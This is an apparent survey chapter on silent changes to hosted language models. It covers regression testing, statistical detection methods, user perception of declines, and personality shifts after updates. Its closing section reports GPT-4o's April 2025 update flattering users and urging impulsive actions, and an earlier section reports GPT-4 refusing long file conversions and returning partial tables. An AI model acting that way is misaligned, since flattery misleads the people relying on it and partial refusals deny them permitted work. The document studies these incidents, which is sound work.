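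An update can also change which prompt is best. OpenAI planned to retire text-davinci-003 in January 2024, so its customers had to move to another model. With the old model, a detailed prompt had scored 93.8% on the comments dataset, slightly ahead of a short prompt with two examples. With the replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the detailed prompt scored 73.3% and the short one 82.0%. A customer who kept the detailed prompt would have lost about 20 points, and switching to the short one would have recovered almost 9 of them.

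Conventional regression tests compare a program's output with a stored correct one. *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (2025) questions whether this works for language models, because the same prompt can return different answers. An exact-match test rejects a correct answer that is worded differently. Even a test that accepts any correct wording fails at random if the model is sometimes wrong. Suppose a model succeeds on each test 90% of the time, both before and after an update. All 50 tests in a suite would then pass only about once in 200 runs, even though the model has not become worse.

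Ma and colleagues recommend testing groups of similar inputs and raising an alarm only when a group's score falls by more than a set amount. In their GitHub data, 90% of the lost answers concerned toxic discussions, which made up 43% of the total, so a single overall score would not show where the losses were. They also recommend keeping a record of prompt versions, since an older prompt may suit a new model better, and allowing for randomness. The last of these can take many samples, because a customer needs about 200 answers from each version to detect a fall in a group's success rate from 90% to 80% four times out of five.

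Some requirements can be checked strictly. A program that reads a model's output may need valid JSON, a standard data format, with nothing around it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual comparison of Claude models on programming tasks. Opus 4.5 wrapped some results in extra data, Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and Haiku 3.5 added explanations when only code was wanted. Average correctness scores can miss such failures. Sonnet 4 also wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change was the cause, but random variation could also explain a single failure.

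*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically running a fixed set of high-value test cases, including past failures, whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. The tests flag broken constraints, such as new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks of sensitive data, but ignore changes in wording.

How well a test guards against regressions depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. In nearly every model family, one widely used prompt led to much higher rates of lost correct answers than another. The paper rejects the assumption that customers can upgrade simply by changing the model's name in their software. After a successful upgrade, returning to the old model can lose more correct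 answers than the upgrade did.

*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio moves its prompts to a new model. Its engineers run a set of tests on it, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until everything passes. They then run wider regression tests on the existing workload and add any new failures to the first set. Tursio says its first migration took a couple of months and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks.

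A customer can only start such a migration if she knows that the model is changing. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, therefore advises running prompt tests continuously to catch silent updates.

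## Detecting silent changes in hosted models

Continuous prompt tests can catch a silent update, but only on tasks the customer has written tests for. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper, more general ways to detect changes in hosted models from the outside.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to the problem by comparing the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on several tasks. On a balanced set of 1,000 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programs that ran and passed their tests without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took these results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

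*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the study compared two snapshots with different names, so it measured how much an update can change a model, not whether a provider changes a model under a fixed name.

### Capability and behavior

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor objected to the popular reading that the model had become less capable. A model's *capability* is what it can do when given a suitable prompt, and its *behavior* is what it does with a particular prompt. Chatbots acquire most of their capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which developers don't repeat. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and can bring out a capability or suppress it. A provider that fine-tunes regularly can therefore change a model's behavior a lot while its capabilities stay about the same.

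The first version of the study tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers, all of them prime, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor asked the same snapshots about 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither was really checking for divisors. Accuracy fell in the original test because the model's usual guess had changed and every number was prime.

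The balanced set of 1,000 numbers does not fully settle the dispute. The June version's 51% is what a model would score by giving the same answer every time, but the March version's 84% is too high for a model that called nearly everything prime. The choice of composites may explain the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, which removed easy cases such as even numbers. Both results could be right if the balanced set included those easy cases.

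Another of Chen's tasks, in which the models had to count happy numbers, separates capability from behavior more clearly. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

| GPT-4's accuracy | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Question with an instruction to reason step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |

The June version did slightly better on the plain question. It lost the benefit of the instruction because it had largely stopped following it.

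The fall in working code also came from a change in behavior, because the June version wrapped its programs in formatting marks that stopped them from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March.

Changed behavior can hurt a user as much as lost capability. A developer whose software ran GPT-4's programs directly would have seen most of them fail in June, even though the model had become better at writing them. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist who built data interfaces on GPT, described the same experience in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*: developers come to trust a behavior, it changes without their knowledge, and the application built on it starts to fail. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and add that a change can waste the effort users put into finding prompts that work, which is often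 considerable.

Chen and colleagues put 1,506 survey questions to GPT-3.5, and 27% of its opinions differed between the March and June versions. They also ran each version twice to measure how much its answers vary without an update. The answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Any method for detecting updates has to distinguish their effects from this ordinary variation.

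### Comparing samples of text

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) detect changes with a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same source. The test needs only the text of the answers.

1. Take 25 passages of 100 characters from Wikipedia, in five languages, and ask the hosted model to continue them. Collect about 10 continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long.
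2. Collect the same number from a trusted reference. This can be a copy of the published weights, or the same service at an earlier date.
3. Measure the similarity of two continuations of the same passage by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets:

Distance = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

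5. Shuffle the continuations between the sets many times and recalculate. If shuffled sets rarely produce so large a distance, the two sources probably differ.

The researchers tried this on models they had altered themselves. The alterations included quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run, and watermarking, which nudges the choice of words so that the provider can later recognize its own text. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It detected the mildest form of quantization, which halves the number of digits, much less often.

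*Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?* reports tests of 31 endpoints from nine providers of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. The test found that 11 endpoints produced different outputs from the weights Meta had published, while chance alone would produce one or two such results at its 5% false-alarm rate. Some endpoints were further from the original than a different language model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

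*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeats a similar comparison every few hours. It sends 800 requests for answers of a few tokens each, converts the answers into vectors of numbers and compares them with a baseline. It adds up the evidence over successive checks, and when it flags a change, it uses the latest answers as the new baseline. In trials on a model the team hosted itself, the next hourly check detected a new version, quantization and a switch of the software that runs the model. A small reduction in temperature, the setting that controls randomness, took 18 checks to detect.

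The team also monitored Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at several providers. In November 2025, Moonshot's endpoint never changed, while almost every check of DeepInfra's endpoint detected a change. An endpoint that varies this much has no stable baseline, so a single real update would be hard to identify.

### Tracking the log probability of one token

Frequently testing models by their text output gets expensive. DailyBench ran a set of standard tests on five models four times a day, but its developer stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues cut the cost by using log probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every candidate token before picking one, and some services return the logarithms of the highest few. These numbers contain much more information than the chosen token alone.

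The method sends a single letter, "x", and asks for one token of output together with the log probabilities of the top candidates. These fluctuate between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches whose size depends on demand. The researchers therefore average each token's log probability over a set of requests and compare the averages from two periods:

S = average over tokens of |average log probability in period 1 − average log probability in period 2|

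As in the text comparison, shuffling the requests between the periods shows how large S would be by chance.

The comparison used 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models, made by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise. The ROC score measures how well each method ranks altered models above unaltered ones. The costs are calculated for a customer who sends every prompt once an hour for a year, at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

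| Method | What it sends | Cost per year | ROC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | The letter "x" | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy on a test | 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 |
| Gao's text comparison | 25 passages to continue | $146 | 0.67 |

The log-probability method and the algebra test performed similarly, with overlapping margins of error, so the log-probability method's clearest advantage is its lower price. It also caught full fine-tuning on a single example, but all three methods struggled with LoRA, a common kind of adapter.

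Most services don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them. Providers can also block the method, deliberately or not. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. A provider could also recognize the letter "x" and return a stored reply. The method would also miss a change that shortens answers without affecting the first token.

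### Four months of monitoring

Chauvin and colleagues used the method to monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for over four months, collecting more than 1.7 million responses. They compared each run of 24 hourly samples with the next, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the monitoring probably missed many smaller changes.

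They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The tracking time in the table adds up the periods for all of a provider's endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Tracking time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
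| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, though users might expect them to be the most stable because anyone can download the original weights. This is partly because most of the monitored endpoints served open-weight models. But open models also changed more often per endpoint, about 1.1 times a year compared with about 0.3 for closed models, assuming that all the Azure, OpenAI and xAI endpoints served closed models and the rest served open ones. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there may have been 35 separate events.

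In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about the changes they had found by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed a particular change, so nobody outside these companies knows how many of the 37 detected changes were real or what caused them.

### Tests that need no log probabilities

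Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to get similar sensitivity from the output tokens alone. They use "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At a very low temperature, even a tiny change breaks the tie. For two leading tokens whose logits differ by g, at temperature T:

Probability of the leading token = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−g/T))

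If two tokens' logits are tied for the highest, each token appears half the time at any temperature. If an update then moves the logits 0.01 apart, the leading token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to 50.25%, a change that would take hundreds of thousands of samples to detect reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a few samples are enough. For a prompt with one clear favorite, a low temperature makes small changes harder to detect, because the model keeps giving the same answer before and after the update.

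In practice, a customer would do the following:

1. Send many random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep five that produce more than one answer.
2. Send each of the five prompts 50 times to record how often each answer appears.
3. At every later check, send each prompt three times and compare the answers with the record.

One prompt would not be enough because, even if the model hasn't changed, three samples from an exact two-way tie all agree a quarter of the time, making the tie look broken. All five prompts would do this together in only about one in a thousand checks.

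On altered versions of nine open-weight models, the method reached a ROC score of 0.9 for $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best text-only rival, a temperature-zero version of Gao's test, reached 0.88 for $67 a year. The $2.20 covers a full check of 15 requests every hour, while the $0.14 for log probabilities covers one request an hour, so the cost per request is about the same.

The method doesn't work everywhere. The researchers found border inputs on 73% to 78% of the 131 endpoints they tested, depending on how hard they searched. They could not see the first token on two endpoints because the provider hid the model's reasoning. They also left out expensive models, so the success rate is weak evidence about the leading ones. Border inputs for one model are usually not border inputs for another, so a customer may need to search again after every change.

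The team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched a public notice that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model on January 29, 2026. Customers who did not read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model by name and received the new one.

A related group of tests checks whether a reseller supplies the model it advertises. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) send a model a total of 250 requests covering five simple choices, such as picking a number or a color. Models differ in how often they give each answer, so the researchers compare the distribution of answers with that from a trusted endpoint. An audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048, but the method is less useful when the provider is the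 only source of the model, because customers need a trusted endpoint for comparison.

### What a detected change shows

A positive result on any of these tests shows that the outputs changed, but not why. The provider may have quantized the model, moved it to other chips, added a hidden prompt, altered a sampling setting or replaced the weights. Miao and colleagues found that different settings could make an endpoint fail their test even when the model was the same. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), another method for checking hosted models, starts from the premise that a customer who sees only the answers can't tell a harmless engineering choice from a failure to deliver what the provider advertised.

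The cause of a change sometimes becomes known, and it can be mundane. After Leshin and colleagues detected a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers because a machine had failed. One of the 37 changes in the log-probability study, on a model served by Chutes, altered the text of the tokens but not their probabilities. This probably reflects a superficial change to how the software splits text into tokens.

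A detectable change also may not matter to a user. The log-probability test can detect fine-tuning on a single conversation, which hardly anyone would notice in use. It counts all the listed tokens equally, including ones the model almost never picks. A lawyer can't learn from a reply to the letter "x" whether the model has become worse at contracts. To find out, she needs to test it on her own kind of work and compare the answers one by one, as is done to find flips between named versions.

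Tests can also miss real changes. A test of the API can't detect changes made only to a product built on it, such as the spring 2026 changes to Claude Code. In three incidents in 2025, someone deployed a modified system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok to users of the social network X, and a test of the bare model would probably have missed those changes too.

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their method as an alarm that triggers a fuller investigation. This seems the most sensible use, since checking one token every hour costs almost nothing and the customer can save expensive tests for when the check detects a change. *KBF* (2026), a method for checking resellers, is instead designed to ignore harmless changes. It compares a model's most probable answers to questions at the edge of its knowledge, because changes in deployment alter those answers less often. That should mean fewer false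 alarms, but the method may miss small real updates.

### What providers promise about snapshots

Anthropic tells developers that models with the same snapshot date are identical on all platforms and do not change. In its older generations, an undated name such as claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent snapshot of that version, so the model behind it can change. From the 4.6 generation on, Anthropic treats the undated name as a fixed snapshot. It promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but reserves the right to change the systems around the model, including the request router and the safety classifier.

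Changes to default settings can also alter a model's outputs. In 2025 Anthropic changed the default top-p for all models from 0.999 to 0.99, so developers who had not set the value themselves got slightly different outputs from the same weights. The change was not silent, because Anthropic announced it in its *Release Notes* and explained how to restore the old value.

OpenAI promises less about how one snapshot compares with the next. In *Backward compatibility*, a page of its API reference, it tells developers to expect the same prompt to work differently in a later snapshot, and classes such changes as backward compatible. OpenAI uses the term to mean that a customer's software can still connect and read the reply, whereas Bansal and colleagues use it to mean that the new version keeps the old one's correct answers. OpenAI does not promise that, and advises developers to pin a version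 and run their own tests. Its undated model names can be pointers too. According to its *Changelog*, requests for gpt-5.6 go to a model called gpt-5.6-sol.

Chauvin's team found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, which is consistent with OpenAI's promises. However, their strict threshold would have hidden small changes. The study does not test Anthropic's promises because Anthropic was not among the 10 providers.

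Pinning also requires the provider to offer a fixed version of the model. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated snapshot of the GPT-5 chat model, which OpenAI offered as gpt-5-chat-latest. The user was willing to let OpenAI keep its system prompt secret and wanted only a version whose behavior would not change after researchers had published results based on it.

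## Whether users notice a change, and whether they are right

A monitoring program can detect a tiny shift in the probability of one token, but people have to judge a system from its answers to questions that differ each time. Two groups of researchers have tested how well people do this, and their results help in judging the complaints that users of Claude and ChatGPT have posted since 2023.

### Telling two face-recognition models apart

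Mohanty and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 252 participants tried to identify people in portraits from the American Civil War. In each of eight trials, a participant saw a portrait and a ranked list of similar faces, and marked any they thought showed the same person. The list came from either Azure's 2017 model or its 2021 model, chosen at random for each trial. After every trial except the first, participants said whether they thought the model was the same as in the previous trial.

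On the study's 20 portraits, the old model found an average of 54% of the correct matches and returned 378 faces, while the new one found 76% and returned 20. Despite this difference, only 48.9% of the participants' 1,764 judgments were right.

| Between two trials | Participants said "different" | Participants said "same" |
|---|---|---|
| The model changed | 57.0% | 43.0% |
| The model stayed the same | 61.6% | 38.4% |

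Participants said "different" most of the time whether or not the model had changed, and slightly more often when it had not. Their answers therefore gave almost no information about whether the model had changed, although the researchers conclude that participants were better at noticing a change than at noticing that nothing had changed. People may tend to answer yes when asked whether a system has changed.

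The participants probably mistook differences between portraits for differences between models. Almost every trial used a new portrait, and the old model returned 4 faces for one portrait and 849 for another. Chatbot users have the same problem because they rarely ask the same question twice.

Participants also ignored a strong clue, the number of faces returned in each trial, which the screen showed. The old model returned more than 600 for nine of the 20 portraits, while the new one never returned more than 142. Neither this number nor the response time, which the researchers deliberately varied, significantly affected the judgments. Participants relied on their own impression of each model's accuracy, and each match they thought they had found raised their rating by about 24 points on a scale from −100 to 100.

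Participants did not know which model they had used, but over about 2,000 trials they gave the new one an average rating of 34 and the old one 18. The better model got the higher average rating, although individuals could not say when the model had changed.

The update improved participants' own work only slightly. They marked 62.6% of the correct matches in the new model's lists, compared with 56.1% in the old model's, and accepted wrong faces about as often with both. These percentages count only matches that the model had already listed. The new model's main advantage is that it finds more matches, so the total benefit was probably larger. Participants had only eight trials, and regular users might become better at noticing changes.

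### What regular users believed

Mohanty and colleagues then studied ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such portraits. In April 2023 the site added the new model and a button for switching between it and the old one. Over two weeks, each user investigated ten photographs with both models and kept a diary. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27, and both together for 19. Some liked the old model's long lists because a match might be far down, while others gave up after the first 50 faces.

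The users also formed folk theories, which are informal explanations of how a system works. One thought the new model was faster, although both took the same time to return results. Another guessed that it read words on the photographs as well as faces. Two suspected that the old model gave extra weight to hats. One found that the new model matched eyes, ears and mouths better, while another trusted the old one to use a wider range of features.

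These users knew that the model had changed and could compare the versions directly, but they still disagreed about what was different. Ten enthusiasts are too few to show how common any of these beliefs is. Their diaries do suggest that people learn little from a "new model" label about where the model will make mistakes.

### When only the explanations change

An update can also change how people feel about a system even when its answers stay the same. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) recruited online workers to judge 30 cases each with an AI's help, and announced an update after the first 15. Different groups then saw different explanations for the AI's predictions, but the predictions were the same for everyone.

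Each explanation named the two features that had most influenced the model's prediction. After the update, these were either the same two the old model would have named, different by about one, or almost completely different. In one experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most of them knew little about. In two others, 394 and 412 people predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan.

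The table compares people whose explanations changed almost completely with those whose explanations stayed the same. Trust and satisfaction are self-reported, and the differences are in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Trust | Satisfaction | Acceptance of the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Loans: from irrelevant features (state, month) to relevant ones (income, credit score) | +0.27 | +0.38 | No reliable effect |
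| Loans: from relevant features to irrelevant ones | −0.20 | −0.39 | No reliable effect |

The margins of error for the two trust figures just include zero. The effects on trust were clearer and about twice as large among people who had correctly learned the old model's patterns, and these people also noticed the changed explanations more readily. Only 98 of the 361 people in the mushroom experiment had learned all three patterns the researchers asked about.

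People who saw a bigger change in the explanations also tended to think the new model was more accurate, although nobody told them whether any prediction was right. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect an update to be an improvement and treat a large difference as a sign of a large improvement.

In the loan experiments, trust and satisfaction changed, but people accepted the AI's advice as often as before. A provider that surveys its users could therefore see satisfaction fall even though the answers are just as good and people rely on them just as much. The researchers made the changes in the explanations unusually obvious, so a typical update would probably have a smaller effect.

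### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Outside laboratory studies, nobody can be sure what changed until the provider investigates. Claude Code users complained for weeks before Anthropic identified three faults: lower default reasoning effort, a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and a length limit in the system prompt. The following timeline is worked out from the dates Anthropic gives for each fault.

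| Dates in 2026 | Changes in effect |
|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | Lower default effort |
| March 26 to April 6 | Lower default effort and the reasoning bug |
| April 7 to 9 | The reasoning bug |
| April 10 to 15 | None |
| April 16 to 20 | Length limit |

The bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive and led it to choose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' usage limits faster, because the program could no longer reuse stored text from earlier requests. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), symptoms depended on when people used the tool and which features they relied on. Two users might therefore have agreed only that the tool had become worse.

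Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not reproduce the problems in its own use or in its tests. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find, one of which hid it in most command-line sessions. Once engineers were looking for it, they took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Press coverage did not closely match the timing of the faults. In *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints for Fortune on April 14, when none of the three changes was in effect for users who had installed the latest version. Complaints take time to build up and reach the press, so their peak is a poor guide to when a fault began or ended.

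By the time Anthropic published its explanation on April 23, some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses, and that the explanation did not restore everyone's trust. The users were right that the tool had become worse, but anyone who blamed the models was wrong, because, as Willison (2026) notes, the faults were in the software around the models.

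### Other complaints that had a cause

The three infrastructure bugs of 2025 produced even more contradictory reports. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of Claude Code users active during the routing bug had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing bug did not affect the rest. Another bug could keep the model from considering the most probable next word, so the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

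Complaints jumped on August 29, the day a load-balancing change made the routing bug much worse, but Anthropic did not connect the two at first. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. If so, users who blamed the decline on cost-cutting had noticed a real problem but were mistaken about its cause.

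An investigation can also miss a fault. In October 2025, the team behind Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, investigated complaints that it was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team had found no single large cause, only gradual shifts in behavior and several smaller problems. But the developer Fitch wrote in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that a fault OpenAI had shipped on October 1 was still there.

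Because of that fault, programs started by Codex ran with different settings from those in the user's own command line. The fault produced no obvious error message and affected only certain setups, so users could report little more than that the tool felt slow. Fitch described the cause in January 2026, and a fix followed a day later. This is Fitch's own account, and it does not show how many of the complaints the fault explains.

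### The "lazy" GPT-4

The evidence from 2023 is harder to interpret. That November, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. One user, quoted by Digital Trends, wrote that the model refused to convert a file because the file was too long, and supplied only the first three lines of a table.

On December 8, OpenAI (2023) responded to complaints that GPT-4 had become "lazy" by saying that it had not updated the model since November 11 and that the behavior was not intentional. According to Search Engine Roundtable, it later added that differences can be subtle, affect only some prompts, and take customers and staff a long time to notice. These statements are compatible with a real decline, because users who became annoyed in late November might have been noticing the effects of the November 11 update. But that update can't explain all the complaints, since The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into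 complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* describes users as having complained for months.

In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 should now be "much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). OpenAI evidently thought there was something to fix, but its December posts gave no measurements. Unfinished tables can come from a change in behavior even if the model can still write the whole table, as with the formatting marks that stopped GPT-4's programs from running in June 2023.

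Some people who replied to OpenAI's post suggested causes other than an update. Users might have come to expect more, or might have been using the model for a wider range of tasks. One person wondered whether the model imitated people's winter moods when it knew the date, or whether people found it hard to judge such a complex system.

### Why complaints are weak evidence

Chance alone can make an unchanged model seem to get worse. Suppose an assistant fails on 10% of requests and a user sends it 20 a day. She will see two failures on an average day, but five or more on about 4% of days, or about one working day a month. Among 100,000 such users, about 4,300 will see five or more failures on any given day. If a few hundred of them post about it, the model will seem to have suddenly got worse.

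Users may also give a system harder work as they come to trust it. Suppose it succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. If 10% of a new user's tasks are hard, she sees it fail 8.5% of the time. A few months later, when 40% of her tasks are hard, it fails 19% of the time. Its failure rate has more than doubled for her, although the model is the same.

Fading novelty can have a similar effect. Mohanty and colleagues raise the possibility that people favor a model because they know it is new, even if it performs worse. A user who overrates a model in its first weeks will feel that it has declined once she judges it more accurately. This explanation is plausible, but neither of the controlled studies followed people long enough to test it.

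Other people's complaints can also shape what users notice. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users were glad to find that others shared their experience, but they described different problems. One said that Codex kept hanging and asked whether there was an outage, and another called it almost unusable for even the smallest tasks. Once people hear that a model has become worse, they can explain any bad answer that way. Even without such a rumor, the face-recognition participants said "different" in 62% of cases where nothing had changed.

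A lack of complaints is weak evidence too. Users easily notice shorter answers, refusals and delays, but not a small rise in errors. Suppose the 3% drop that Anthropic measured for the length limit meant a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%. To detect that fall four times out of five, a user would need about 2,900 graded tasks from before the change and as many from after it.

Specific complaints are more useful than general ones. Thai characters in an answer to an English question, for example, rarely appear by chance, and an engineer can look for them. Anthropic says that users who described particular changes or posted reproducible examples helped it find the faults in both years.

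### How to tell a real decline from an imagined one

A blind comparison removes the effects of novelty and rumor. Someone runs the same tasks on the old and new versions, hides the labels, shuffles the order and asks the user which answer is better. A Claude Code user could have tested the lower default effort this way, because the program let her switch between effort levels. With 20 pairs, she would pick the better version 15 or more times by luck only about 2% of the time.

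A test of whether people can notice a change at all should also include pairs in which both answers come from the same version, to show how often people report a difference that doesn't exist. Without these pairs, the 57% of changes that the face-recognition participants noticed could look like a modest success.

Regression tests avoid the problem of users' work getting harder, because the tasks stay the same from month to month. But the tests have to reproduce the conditions in which people use the product. A test that started a fresh session for each task would never have triggered the bug in Claude Code's idle sessions. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, and to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the system prompt.

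Developers can use logs to check whether a user's tasks became harder and whether complaints began after a particular update. Logs are most useful when a change reached some users before others, because those who have not yet received it are a comparison group. The two groups should have similar tasks and expectations and hear similar rumors, so a drop in quality that appears only in the updated group probably comes from the change. Developers can create such groups deliberately by releasing a change gradually. However, logs contain private conversations, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited how far its engineers could examine the faulty answers in 2025.

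Users can also keep logs. A developer who saves her prompts and the answers, along with the dates, version number and settings, can resend the prompts when she suspects a decline and have a colleague shuffle the old and new answers so that she can compare them blind. This works even after the provider has withdrawn the old version, as long as she began saving answers before the change.

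## Updates that change an assistant's personality

Regular users learn an assistant's manner as well as its mistakes. After a few weeks, a user knows whether it will respond to a bad day with a paragraph of sympathy or a single sentence, whether it jokes, and whether it can follow her when she jumps between topics. She uses this knowledge to decide what to bring to it. Accuracy tests don't measure any of this. If an update keeps every fact in a reply but drops the warmth, comparing the old and new answers will show no negative flip, and average accuracy can still rise.

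*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) offers a theory of why an AI can feel like a different individual when its style changes. Ru suggests that people in a long relationship with an AI identify it by recognizable features such as its voice, by its usual humor, wording and habits, and by the memories and routines they share with it. After an update, they weigh what has stayed the same against what has changed, and some details count far more than others. A chatbot that keeps its name and its record of past conversations could therefore still seem like a stranger if it loses its sense of humor. Ru wrote the theory for robots with bodies and drew much of it from research on how people recognize each other. No experiment has tested the whole theory, and it matters little for people who treat the assistant purely as a tool.

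### Replika's removal of erotic roleplay

The Replika app gives each user a virtual companion, which some users treat as a friend and others as a romantic partner. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, abruptly removed the companions' erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. According to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues*, the change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom took it as a romantic rejection. Italy fined Luka 5 million euros in 2025 and still bans the app.

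Luka did not announce the change in advance. Users wrote on Reddit that they had "lost" their companions, or that the update had "lobotomized" them. Julian De Freitas, a Harvard Business School researcher who had been following these forums, told Infobae (*Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto*, 2026) that people were using the language of grief rather than that of customer complaints.

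A survey of Replika users taken shortly afterwards fits Ru's theory. According to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, users who felt that their companion had become someone else also reported more mourning and worse mental health. The survey can't show which came first, since users who were already distressed might have judged the change to be greater. Landes writes in *People Are Falling in Love With AI Chatbots* that Luka later gave some users who had joined before February 1, 2023 limited access to earlier models.

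### The flattering GPT-4o of April 2025

An update can also harm users by making an assistant more agreeable. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began rolling back the update on April 28.

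An update that makes an assistant more flattering makes its approval less informative. Suppose that half of a writer's drafts are good, and that her assistant praises 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Of the drafts it praises, 80% are good. If an update makes it praise 95% of the good drafts and 85% of the bad ones, only 53% of the praised drafts are good. A writer who still trusts its praise will send out many more bad drafts, and she has little reason to suspect a fault because the assistant has become more pleasant.

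GPT-4o's flattery came from post-training, which uses a reward signal to score the model's answers. According to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a summary on the forum of the education company DeepLearning.AI, several changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal. One was a new signal based on user feedback, which probably amplified the flattery. The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests and in a limited A/B test that gave some users the new version and others the old. Expert testers had noticed that its behavior "felt slightly off", but OpenAI gave their concerns too little weight.

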